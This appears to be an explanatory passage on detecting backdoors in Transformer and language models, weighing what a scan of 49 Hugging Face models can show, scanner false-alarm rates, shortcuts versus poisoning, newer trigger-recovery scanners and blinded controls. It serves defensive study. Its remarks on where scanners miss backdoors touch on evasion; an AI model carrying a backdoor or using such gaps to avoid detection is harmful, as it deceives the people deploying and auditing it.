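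### What the scan of 49 models can show

CLIBE's developers scanned 49 popular Transformer models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and flagged one as probably containing a dynamic backdoor. The scan gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate because, unlike in laboratory tests such as those of Patronus, nobody knew which models had backdoors.

False alarms alone could account for the one flagged model. If all 49 models were clean, a scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would have a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be 39%. The flag is a reason to investigate that model, and further evidence about its behaviour could greatly raise or lower the estimated probability of a backdoor.

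The scan is also weak evidence of how common backdoors are. Even if the scanner made no mistakes and the 49 models were a random sample, one backdoor among them would be compatible with a true share from below 0.1% to about 11%. In fact, the developers chose popular models. An attacker may find it easier to upload a little-known model for a narrow task, and such a model also attracts less scrutiny.

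In Yan and colleagues' TrojAI results, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. At those rates, if a site had 1,000 classifiers and only ten contained backdoors, PICCOLO would flag about eight of the ten and about 40 clean models, so about one flag in six would be correct. DBS, with a false alarm rate of 17%, would flag about 168 clean models. The 48 models that CLIBE did not flag could still contain backdoors, since a scanner can miss backdoors trained in ways its developers did not test.

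Investigators may also disagree about what counts as a backdoor. A scanner that looks for abstract features might flag a clean model that has learned an accidental shortcut, as Shen and colleagues' unpoisoned BERT may have done with Bible-style sentences. Such a shortcut could affect users in the same way as a backdoor, but it would not be evidence of an attack. Poisoned examples in the training data would be much stronger evidence, but people who publish models often do not publish the data.

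Newer scanners are built for language models that generate text. Liu and Zou mention two. BAIT, from 2025, is designed to recover the output that the attacker wants, and a method that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 extracts and reconstructs triggers. Both check whether a model is compromised, so a company could use either before deployment and still filter individual inputs afterwards.

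Future scans of public models would be easier to interpret if they included controls. Researchers could add clean models and models with planted backdoors, trained at several intensities and on several kinds of text, without telling the people running the scanner which is which. The results would give a detection rate for the kinds of backdoor planted and a false-alarm rate for the clean models.
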